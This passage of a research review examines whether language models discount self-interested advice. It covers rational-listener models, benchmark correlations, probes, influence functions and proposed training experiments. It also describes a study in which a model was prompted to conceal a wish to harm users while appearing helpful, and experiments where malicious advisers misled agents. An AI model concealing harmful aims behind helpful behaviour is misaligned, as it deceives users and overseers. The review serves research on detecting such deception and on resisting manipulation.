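The speaker then considers how a naive listener would react to each possible utterance u. If π(a | u) is the probability that this listener takes action a after hearing u, the speaker chooses u with probability

P_S(u) ∝ exp{β Σ R_joint(a) π(a | u)}.

The sum runs over the possible actions. The parameter β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance, and at β = 0 the speaker picks at random.

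A vigilant listener reasons backwards, from the utterance to the rewards that would have led someone to say it:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_L, R_S, λ) P(R_L) P(R_S) P(λ).

The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about her own reward, the speaker's reward and the speaker's benevolence. If she is unsure about the speaker's reward or benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

In a hypothetical case, an adviser must recommend one of two funds, A or B, to a client. Each fund has an even chance of being good for her (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and the adviser knows what each is worth. He earns a commission worth 1 if she buys A and nothing if she buys B. A naive client buys whatever he recommends. In this example λ is 0.5 and β is 10, the same β that Oktar and colleagues used in their simulations.

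If A is bad and B is good, recommending A gives him a joint reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and recommending B gives him 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. He is indifferent, so he recommends A half the time. In the other three cases, he recommends A at least 99% of the time. After he recommends A, the client's belief that A is good should therefore be

(1.00 + 0.99) / (1.00 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57.

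Without the commission it would be 0.75. It can't go higher, because even an honest adviser has to name a fund when both are bad.

| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | Belief that A is good, no commission | Belief that A is good, commission on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The commission "explains away" the recommendation, because the adviser would probably have made it whatever the fund was like. The commission matters less when the adviser cares about the client. A purely selfish adviser is useless even without a commission, since he has no reason to lie but no reason to get the answer right either. Advice against the adviser's own interest is far more informative. If the adviser with λ = 0.5 recommends B and gives up his commission, the client should be 99% sure that B is good.

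People reason roughly like this. A follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), asked 626 people to judge recommendations from speakers with different relationships and payments. Their average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's reward from their benevolence (λ − R_S), explained just as much of the variation.

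The researchers ran a second experiment to separate the two accounts. In it, the speaker and listener gained together, for example by splitting a referral bonus, and a larger bonus made people trust the advice more. The rational model predicts this once it includes the link between the two rewards, and its correlation with people's judgements was 0.96 in all three scenarios. The simple rule still predicted less trust, and its correlations ranged from −0.21 to −0.59. A reader who merely distrusts anyone with a stake would therefore fail only the second test.

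### Advice, spying and referral bonuses

In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan tested people with a two-player game that Wu and colleagues later adapted for models. Both players look at pictures of coloured circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. The first player sees easy pictures, and the second sees harder ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player learns either a number the first player chose to send as advice or, by "spying", the first player's actual guess.

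GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each played both parts, moved their guesses less after advice than after spying, as described earlier, and less when the players were competing than when they shared the winnings. However, the instructions stated that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the true guess. The models therefore had to apply a warning, which is easier than noticing a motive unaided. When they reasoned in writing first, they were also more trusting than people. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying.

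The second experiment used the scenarios from the human studies. In one, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommends a credit card for a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, which makes 16 combinations. The other scenarios involve estate agents on commission and doctors who take payments from a drug company.

The language model rated the quality of the offer, how much the payment would matter to the speaker, and how much the speaker cared about the listener. Wu and colleagues put the last two ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's rating of quality. The test therefore measures whether a language model's belief in the advice follows from its own view of the adviser.

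| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
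| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The larger models that answered without extended reasoning did best. Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition and the others at least 40 times, so noise may account for part of the gap. Noise probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

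There are three reasons to be careful with the high correlations. First, the speaker's and listener's rewards were independent in these scenarios, so a model that only subtracted payment from benevolence would also have done well. The version with a shared bonus would show whether models do more than that. Second, each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, and seeing both a $10 and a $1,000 bonus for the same card makes it obvious that the bonus is supposed to matter. Third, a correlation doesn't measure the size of a discount. Ratings of 51, 50, 49 and 48 for the four bonuses would correlate with the rational model as well as ratings of 90, 60, 30 and 0, although the first set shows almost no discount.

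### Real sponsorships

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from 300 sponsor messages in YouTube videos so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the products. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the quality of each product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber and the YouTuber's concern for viewers. Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

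Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31. The improvement was statistically significant in 8 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the added sentence, the models did better on the shortest quarter of the messages than on the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that other details in a long message distract models from the motive.

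The experiment doesn't show that the models believed the adverts, because all 300 messages were sponsored and the prompt said so. A model that took 30 points off every product because someone had paid for the praise would be vigilant, but its correlation could be near zero, because the test only compares sponsored messages with each other. Incentives probably vary much less among these messages than between no bonus and a $1,000 bonus. A model might also have sensible reasons to rate one product above another that have nothing to do with the YouTuber. A better test would put the same product description in two sets of prompts, one attributing it to a sponsor message and the other to a customer with nothing to sell, and compare the ratings.

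*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that match Wu's too closely to count as independent evidence. Its experiment is set in language teaching, with tutors who recommend translations instead of friends who recommend credit cards. Yet its correlations for all ten models are identical to Wu's to three decimal places, and so are its results for GPT-4o and Claude on real transcripts. Two experiments with different tasks and data would not agree this exactly. The paper's claim that a more detailed prompt improves vigilance therefore has no reliable baseline.

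### Newer models and hostile advisers

Wu's models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson and colleagues tested six more recent models on agent tasks, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. Malicious advice lowered their success rates by about 41 percentage points on average, and a model's success at a task without advice did not significantly predict its success under malicious advice.

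This test differs from Wu's because the prompt described the adviser only as an external source of suggestions, so the agent had to infer bad intentions from the advice itself. When Robinson and colleagues added a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative, success under malicious advice rose by 18 points. The warning made almost no difference when the agents chose between code changes, where a bad suggestion is harder to spot.

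They also built a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that keeps a running estimate of the adviser's helpfulness. It uses separate queries to get the action the model would take unaided and a rating of the advised action's value, from −1 to 1. The harness follows the advice only if its estimate of the adviser exceeds its estimate of the model's own skill. It recovered 36 of the points that models had lost under malicious advice, but removed 17 of the 20 points they had gained from good advice. In both cases, models ended up within about 4 points of their scores without an adviser.

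The arithmetic may explain this. The estimate of the adviser starts at 0.5, and one good suggestion, valued at 0.54 on average, raises it to only about 0.57. The models solved roughly 70% of the tasks unaided, so in the two tasks that consist of a single decision, the harness would usually ignore good advice as well as bad. An adviser would have to be consistently helpful over several steps before the model trusted it.

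Vigilance means telling good advice from bad, so a model that ignores everyone isn't vigilant. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) separates questions that an agent reliably gets right from those it reliably gets wrong. A simulated user then pushes for a different answer, which is wrong for the first group and right for the second. A vigilant agent should give way only on the second group, while a stubborn one would hold out on both.

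Small models show a cruder failure. As mentioned earlier, those in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* followed even a source that was supposedly never right. Its typical hint multiplied the odds of the option it named by about 7 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 6 for Gemma 4 E2B. With four options, the rational change in the log-odds for a source that is right with probability r is

log(3r / (1 − r)).

Raising r from 5% to 95% should therefore increase the shift by 5.89. It increased by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

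Stated motives had a larger effect than stated accuracy. The same study attributed hints to a professor, a friend, the user's dog and "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

| Source of the hint | Typical change in the odds, Qwen | Typical change in the odds, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | × 47 | × 31 |
| Dog | × 11 | × 8 |
| Malicious actor | × 1.6 | × 1.5 |

Both models discounted the malicious actor heavily, and much more than the dog. They still became slightly more likely to choose the answer he suggested, although someone trying to mislead would normally name a wrong one. This shift may have little to do with trust, since Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. The models could move away from an option when the hint was explicit. Both became less likely to choose C when told that a professor thought the answer was not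 C.

Post-training may cause some of this. In the study, a small transformer first learned to ignore an uninformative source. The researchers then rewarded it for choosing whichever option a hint named, and it began to follow the uninformative source too. This kind of training balances the reward R against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, it adds R/β to the log-odds of the named option, whoever gave the hint. With the study's values of R = 1 and β = 0.6, that is about 1.7, which multiplies the odds by about 5. Robinson and colleagues also suspect that training on human approval makes models too trusting. Neither study shows that this happened to the commercial models, but a model could in principle learn sensible discounts in pretraining and lose some of them later.

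### From reading to training

Wu and colleagues write that their data contradict the worry that language models can't exercise vigilance because of their training. This is fair as a claim about how models read, since next-token prediction followed by post-training evidently doesn't prevent a model from giving less weight to a friend's recommendation when the friend earns $1,000 from it. The data are much weaker evidence about how models learn from web text.

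Wu and colleagues list no base models among those they tested, so post-training could have produced the vigilance or weakened it. The base-model results in Yao's study suggest that some discounting in context comes from pretraining, but they concern a stranger who is usually wrong, which is a matter of competence rather than motive.

Pretraining could also teach vigilance without the language model ever discounting a self-interested author. Many people on the web complain about commissions, kickbacks and paid reviews. From these complaints, a language model could learn to predict how a sensible person would react to a paid recommendation, and give that reaction when asked. The results of the second experiment fit this explanation. For the larger non-reasoning language models, people's answers were closer, on average, to the language model's own answers than to the rational model's predictions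 from that language model's ratings.

The rational model has two parts. The first, P_S, predicts what a speaker will say, and the second infers the truth from the speaker's words. Predicting a tout's next word requires only P_S, as with the drill sellers. Inferring the truth helps when later text depends on whether the tout was right, as when the next replies in a forum thread come from people who bought the shares and lost money. Pretraining can therefore reward a model for discounting the tout's claims in context, within a single document, but this does not require the model to change its weights less when it trains on the tout's words.

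There is still a plausible way for vigilance to carry over. While a model reads the tout's claim, its activations may represent his motive, and those activations affect how training changes the weights. Take one layer with input activations x and an error signal δ. A training step of size η changes the layer's weights by −η δ xᵀ. When the layer later receives a different input x′, this step has changed its output by

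−η δ (x · x′).

The more x′ resembles x, the more of what the model learned carries over. If x represents both the mining company and the tout, a neutral question about the company matches only the company part of x, so the model uses less of what it learned.

But the analyst's claim is tied to her just as the tout's is tied to him. If the neutral question overlaps with each to the same degree, say 0.6, the two claims carry over equally and D, the difference in how far the model internalises them, is zero. A discount appears only if the neutral question resembles the analyst's writing more than the tout's, or if the error signals differ. Representing a motive is therefore not enough to produce a discount, just as recognising a warning notice was not enough in the experiments with implanted claims.

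Pretraining documents also look more like the YouTube transcripts than the credit card scenarios. They are long, they rarely state the size of a payment, and nothing prompts the model to think about incentives. Under these conditions, Wu's models allowed for motives least consistently. The small models in the second experiment did much worse than the large ones, and a large model early in its training may be similarly limited. It could be trained on many promotional pages before it can infer their authors' motives.

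Even if vigilance did carry over, models would fail to discount some self-interested authors. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) studies speakers who mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Its example is an investigator with drug company funding who reports that some patients improved and leaves out that most did not. Oktar's model can be extended to such cases, because a listener who knows the investigator's motive can ask why he did not give the overall figure. The kind of learning seen in the source-tag experiments would have more trouble with them. Those models learned to discount a source because other documents contradicted it, and nothing contradicts a true statement, so the investigator would look reliable.

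Wu's scenarios could be used to test directly whether the discount a model applies in context carries over to training. An experimenter would invent 16 credit cards and write documents in which each of the 16 speakers recommends one of them, with only the relationship and the bonus worded differently. One copy of a base model would read each recommendation in a prompt and rate the card. Other copies would train on the documents, with the cards reassigned among the speakers for each copy, and then rate the cards with no speaker mentioned. Dividing the discount after training by the discount in context would show how much carries over, where 0 means none and 1 means all. A second set of documents, in which the speaker and the new customer split the bonus, would show whether any remaining discount depends on the speaker's incentives or just on the mention of money.

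## Probes for source and intent, and tracing answers to documents

The behavioural tests use a model's answers to measure how it treats an author. Probes and data attribution are more direct. A probe tests whether a model's activations carry some piece of information, such as whether the author of a post has something to sell. Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to an answer, so in principle it could show whether a promoter's posts influenced a model less than an analyst's reports did.

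### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that the author of a forum post owns the shares he recommends. She collects a few hundred posts by owners and non-owners, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h, for each post. The model's weights stay fixed. She then fits one weight for each number (together called w) and a constant b, so that

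p(owner | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for owners' posts and close to 0 for the others. Finally, she tests the probe on posts it was not fitted to.

A probe that uses thousands of numbers per post can fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred posts, so only its accuracy on new posts is useful evidence. Even that accuracy can come from a shortcut, such as detecting mining if the owners in the sample mostly write about it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example from a different task, in which a probe that could tell AI-written from human-written newspaper text reversed the labels on chat messages.

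To check whether a probe relies on shortcuts, researchers can test it on authors, topics or wordings absent from its training data, compare it with a classifier that only counts words, or check how well it learns arbitrary labels. If the probe passes, a simple formula can recover the information at that point in the model. If it fails, the information may still be at another token or layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. The information may also have affected the model earlier, as in the source-tag experiments, where probes found no trace of a tag that had already changed what the model learned.

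### Why a readable feature may go unused

Suppose a layer has just two numbers, where h₁ represents whether the company has a drilling licence and h₂ represents whether the author owns its shares. The model's score for answering "yes, it has a licence" is 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe could read share ownership perfectly from h₂, even though ownership has no effect on the answer.

More generally, if the answer's score depends on the activations through weights a, then moving the activations a distance α along the probe's direction w changes the score by

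α (a · w),

which is zero when the two directions are at right angles. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model answers. In activation patching, they instead replace some of the activations with those from another prompt. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to what either intervention will do.

Training doesn't reliably remove information that a model has no use for. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a probe could detect from a model's activations when the model had learned about someone. They then trained the model for another 30 passes on data from all six training stages mixed together, which gave it no reward for keeping the stages apart. The probe's accuracy at telling the first stage from the last fell from over 90% to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by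 chance. They suggest that training puts no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that does no harm. A model could likewise retain information about who made a claim without using it.

### Where a model computes an outlet's reputation

Unlike most probing work, *Brand-as-Memory*, by Chih-Ting Liao and Xin Cao, also tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. It studies vision-language models, so its results may not carry over to text-only models.

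The researchers rendered news articles as screenshots under different mastheads and asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no". For their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over six articles ranged from +6.3 under the masthead of *The New York Times* to −4.6 under the *National Enquirer*'s. If only those two answers are counted, the probabilities of "yes" are 99.8% and 1%. The model's ranking of all eight outlets broadly matched professional ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88, although it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly.

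Liao and Cao varied reputation and evidence independently to compare their effects. Each article had one version that cited named people and public records, and a "red-flag" version that presented the same facts sensationally and relied on anonymous sources.

| Outlet | Well-sourced article | Red-flag article |
|---|---|---|
| Four reputable outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Four disreputable outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

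Changing the outlet moved the score by about 5.8, while changing the evidence moved it by about 3.3, a ratio of 1.79. The paper calls this "source override" because the outlet determines whether the model answers yes or no when the outlet and the evidence conflict. The model had detected the difference in evidence, since its answers about whether an article cited specific named sources depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

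The override itself doesn't alarm me much, since the question is about the news source and one well-sourced article is only modest evidence about the *National Enquirer*. Asking whether the story is true would better test for misplaced trust. The reputable outlets also appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid layout, but layout alone moved the score by only about one unit.

The search for where the model computes reputation shows why probes need controls. A simple probe separated reputable from disreputable outlets perfectly at every layer, including the first, where the model has done little processing, so it was presumably relying on the outlet's name. Probes of the same kind also learned arbitrary labels for the outlets with 64% accuracy on average. The researchers therefore trained a different probe to predict the model's own credibility score, and tested it each time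 on an outlet left out of its training. This probe worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variation in that score.

Activation patching pointed to the same layers. Liao and Cao took activations from a page with the *Daily Mail* masthead and inserted them while the model processed the same page with the *National Enquirer* masthead. This had very little effect up to layer 18, but it closed 37% of the gap between the two outlets' scores at layer 19 and 85% at layer 21. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, showed a similar jump about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

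Finally, they steered the model at layer 20 with a direction linked to low credibility, which shrank the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets on red-flag articles by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. A plain instruction to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet shrank it by 89%, to 0.65. Steering kept three-quarters of the model's sensitivity to evidence, while the instruction more than doubled it, from 3.29 to 8.02. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that instructions work better when they name something to look for.

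The steering result shows that the direction affects the credibility score. It is weaker evidence that steering made the model rely less on reputation, because the researchers steered only the pages from reputable outlets. Anything that made the model less likely to say "yes" on those pages would have narrowed the gap. The direction also lowered the scores of reputable outlets that weren't used to find it, at 61% of the original strength, so it isn't specific to the first eight.

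The effect came from the outlet rather than the author. A web address had much the same effect as a masthead in the main model, but naming the well-known journalist Bob Woodward instead of "a contributor" made almost no difference. The experiment did not give any outlet or author a stake in the story.

### Probes for authors and their aims

Other probes concern the author or speaker more directly, but few concern a motive to mislead. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found that models represent similar political perspectives close together. The three models they probed include Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been through post-training. A political perspective can influence what someone writes, but a sincere partisan and a paid one may share it.

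Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on generated conversations in which one party tries to persuade the other, using only about 100 per category. The probes estimated whether the persuasion was succeeding, what personality the listener had, and whether the speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. The researchers then tested the probes on real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. In one of these, the probe correctly detected a refusal but later misclassified a friendly goodbye as success. Recognising a speaker's technique doesn't reveal their motive, because an honest charity worker and a stock tout can both appeal to their own credibility.

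*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses a cleaner design. In each message, a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The messages end the same way, and only an earlier clause shows which the person wants. Kwon tested a probe for this difference on wordings it had not seen. It reached 99% on the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as on the post-trained versions. A classifier that only counted words scored 48% on the same wordings, no better than chance. Pretraining was therefore enough for these models to represent what a writer wants from the reader.

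The finished models didn't always act on it. When people wanted only praise, Qwen2.5 3B respected this 65% of the time and otherwise offered feedback. Kwon raised the figure to 98% by steering with the direction from a classifier at layer 30. Kwon also tried the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of message at layer 24, where the probe worked best, but this did not steer the replies properly. So even when a feature affects behaviour, the layer where a probe detects it best may not be the best one for steering.

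Nobody in that experiment hides anything, but Amram (2026) comes closer to studying a concealed motive in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. The method uses the base model's predictions instead of a probe. Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest for now. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed any answer that revealed the secret.

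The base version of Olmo then scored each answer x to a question q under two descriptions of the assistant, one with the secret wish (A) and one neutral (B):

Λ = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q).

A single answer usually provides little evidence, but the evidence adds up over many answers. In one example, which compared a secret wish to harm with a secret wish for friendship, Λ was 0.7, enough to double the odds. With 30 answers from each assistant, the base model ranked the secretly harmful one higher 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When asked directly which assistant had written the answers, the finished model scored only 36% and GPT-4.1 scored 48%.

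This supports the early steps of the argument that prediction could teach distrust, since a hidden aim changed the text and a base model's predictions reflected the change. However, the method requires someone to suggest the aim first, and the writer was an AI model following a prompt. The traces it left in the text may be quirks of how models respond to such prompts. A human secretly promoting something would leave different traces, and we don't know whether a base model would detect those equally well.

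### Fake reviews that models can detect but don't

The closest thing to a probe for commercial deception uses an existing collection of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Guests wrote half the reviews, and crowd workers who had never stayed at the hotels wrote the other half. Each half is split evenly between positive and negative reviews. Laubrock trained probes on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and on their finished versions, then tested the probes on hotels excluded from training. The table converts the results into the chance that a probe can tell which review is fake when given one genuine review and one fake one.

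| Judge | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probes on base models | 96–98% |
| Classifier that counts words | 96% |
| Base models' own answers | 52–64% |
| Finished models' own answers | 50–73% |

The models contain information about whether a review is genuine or fake, but their answers barely use it. The base models judged positive reviews more truthful than negative ones, and this explained 41 to 90% of the variation in their judgements. A reader worried about sellers who praise their own goods would be more suspicious of positive reviews. The finished versions mostly lost this bias but called 83 to 92% of all reviews truthful. Laubrock also steered two of the models along the direction that separates genuine from fake reviews, and this changed their answers no more than steering along control directions did.

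Counting words separates fake reviews from genuine ones nearly as well as the probes do. The two kinds of review use different vocabulary, and any good representation of a text will preserve that difference, so the probes' success doesn't show that a base model has a concept of a paid or invented review.

Other results in the study suggest that post-training can change whether an answer uses such information. In every model tested, probes could classify negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", as true or false. Several base models failed to make this distinction in their answers, and post-training corrected this. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI writing to the data used to fine-tune OLMo 2. The model's answers changed considerably, but the results of probes on the text itself changed little. An assistant that discounts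 a sponsored review may therefore be using information that its base model already represented but didn't use in its answers.

Kwon's design could be used to build the missing probe for motive. Each post would say either that the author has just bought the company's shares or that he owns none, and would then end with the same sentence about a drilling licence. If the probe worked on new wordings and new companies, that would show that the base model represents the author's stake. A researcher could then remove the probe's direction from the activations while training the model on claims by touts and analysts. If D, the difference in how far the model internalises the two kinds of claim, was positive before and fell to zero with the direction removed, the discount would depend on the model's representation of the stake.

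### How influence functions work

Data attribution starts from the documents. The ideal test would retrain the model without one document and see how its answer changed, but nobody can repeat pretraining for every document in a corpus. An influence function estimates the result from the finished weights. For a training document z and a question with its answer q, it is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

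where L is the prediction error. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(q), the test gradient, records how the error on the answer would change with each weight.
- ∇L(z), the training gradient, records the same for the document.
- H is the curvature of the average training error. It is large in directions where the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place, so its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the document's effect in those directions.

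The formula follows from two steps. Increasing document z's weight in training by a small amount ε moves the optimal parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Multiplying that movement by the test gradient gives the change in error on the answer, −ε I(z, q). A positive score therefore means the document made the answer more probable. Without H, the formula becomes the product of gradients that Krasheninnikov's team used to explain the effect of source tags.

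Suppose a model has only two weights, one that stores battery life and one that stores sales language. A review and an advertisement both say a cordless drill runs for 12 hours. The review has gradient (1, 0), and the advertisement has (1, 2) because its sales language also affects the second weight. The neutral question "How long does the battery last?" has gradient (1, 0.2) because it sounds slightly like a shop page. The curvature is 2 for the first weight and 10 for the second, since many other advertisements already constrain the second weight.

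| Method | Review | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| With inverse curvature | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| With inverse curvature, scaled to unit length | 1.00 | 0.80 |

By the first method, the advertisement seems much more influential, but only because it shares language with the question. Adjusting for curvature removes most of this advantage. The last row divides each score by the lengths of the two curvature-adjusted gradients. Researchers often do this to stop a few documents with very large gradients from dominating, but here it makes the advertisement look discounted even though both documents' gradients are equally large on the battery weight. A real discount would make the advertisement's gradient on that weight smaller. For example, if its gradient were (0.4, 2), its score with inverse curvature would be 0.24.

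### Attribution at pretraining scale

The main practical obstacle is the curvature matrix H, which would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so every method approximates it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time. They analysed pretrained models and note that the scores concern which answers pretraining made available, not why a finished assistant chose one of them. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which could search all 365 million passages in a web corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters, without first narrowing them down by keyword search.

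More recent attribution methods need less computation or score groups of documents. *STRIDE* (2026) tests its estimates against models trained on 256 different subsets of the data, which is much closer to the ideal test. Its largest model had 1.38 billion parameters and trained on 18.2 billion tokens, about an 800th as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At that size, scores from two older methods had correlations of only 0.07 and 0.11 with the real effects. *STRIDE* reports better accuracy than all earlier methods and runs more than ten times faster than the best of them. *GRASP* (2026) predicts which candidate subsets of pretraining data will be more useful.

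*TiKMiX* (2025) is the most relevant of these for discounting. It scores a whole domain of training data at once so that developers can adjust the mixture. A group score avoids a serious problem with judging documents one at a time. If 60 shops state the same battery life, removing any one page changes almost nothing, so each page may appear to have no influence even though together they taught the model the figure. An honest tester's lone report might score much higher. Someone comparing individual pages could wrongly conclude that the model discounts shops, when the shops' low scores come from repetition.

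None of these results compares self-interested and disinterested authors who make the same claim. Comparing domains such as "shopping pages" and "reviews" would not isolate the effect of authors' motives either, because the domains also differ in subject and style.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

Attribution would be easy to interpret if a model learned each fact from the documents that state it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Under the Influence – of What?*. They trained a small model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and checked 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, whose two names appeared together at least ten times. For each fact the model had learned, they removed the sentences that contained both names, as well as those that contained only one, unless that name was very common. They then trained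 a second model on the remaining text.

Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had learned, but it got others right that the first had missed. For instance, with most mentions of Warsaw gone, the model could pick "Prague" over "Warsaw" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The second model still got about 400 of the first model's facts right, although nearly all the sentences that could have stated them had been removed. Some sentences probably remained because they used other forms of the names. In other cases, the model could have guessed from related facts or from which answers are common.

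Influence scores gave similar results. For the facts that did depend on the removed text, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling the scores to unit length, because a single name carries more weight in a very short text. They also summarise similar findings from earlier work. TrackStar was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that state a fact, and *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis and colleagues, 2024) found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

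A model may answer that a mining company has a licence because it learned from other pages that such companies usually have one, not because of a tout's post that makes the claim. A low score for the post could mean that the model discounted the tout, or that it already gave the claim a high probability and so learned little from the post. The scores also come from the finished weights, where a document the model now predicts well has a small gradient even if it changed the model a lot when it first appeared in training.

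### Using matched documents to measure a discount

Matched documents would remove many of these difficulties. The experimenter would extend the test with the two mining licences to several hundred invented companies and add the analyst's and the tout's reports to a pretraining corpus. The two authors' documents should be equally long and evenly mixed during training.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide a useful way to score such documents. They compare a document's influence on a correct statement with its influence on a version that differs only in the property of interest. For the licence, this would be

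ΔI(z) = I(z, "it has a licence") − I(z, "it has no licence").

The subtraction cancels most of the influence that comes from just mentioning the company or writing about mining. If the average ΔI is lower for the tout's documents than for the analyst's, the model appears to learn less from the tout. The experimenter should not scale the scores to unit length, because the tout's excited prose could make his documents' gradients longer, and scaling would then produce a false discount, as in the drill example.

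The experimenter can check the estimate by retraining the model, once without the tout's documents and once without the analyst's, and measuring how much the model's belief in the licences falls each time. The difference between the two falls is D, now corrected for what the model would have guessed about the companies without those documents. A few such training runs are feasible for models of the size used in *STRIDE*.

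If the influence scores matched the results of retraining on the invented companies, researchers could apply them to real pages where retraining is too expensive, such as advertisements and independent reviews that give the same figure for the same product. They could also repeat the calculation on copies of the base model saved during pretraining to see whether the gap in influence between the two kinds of author widens over time.
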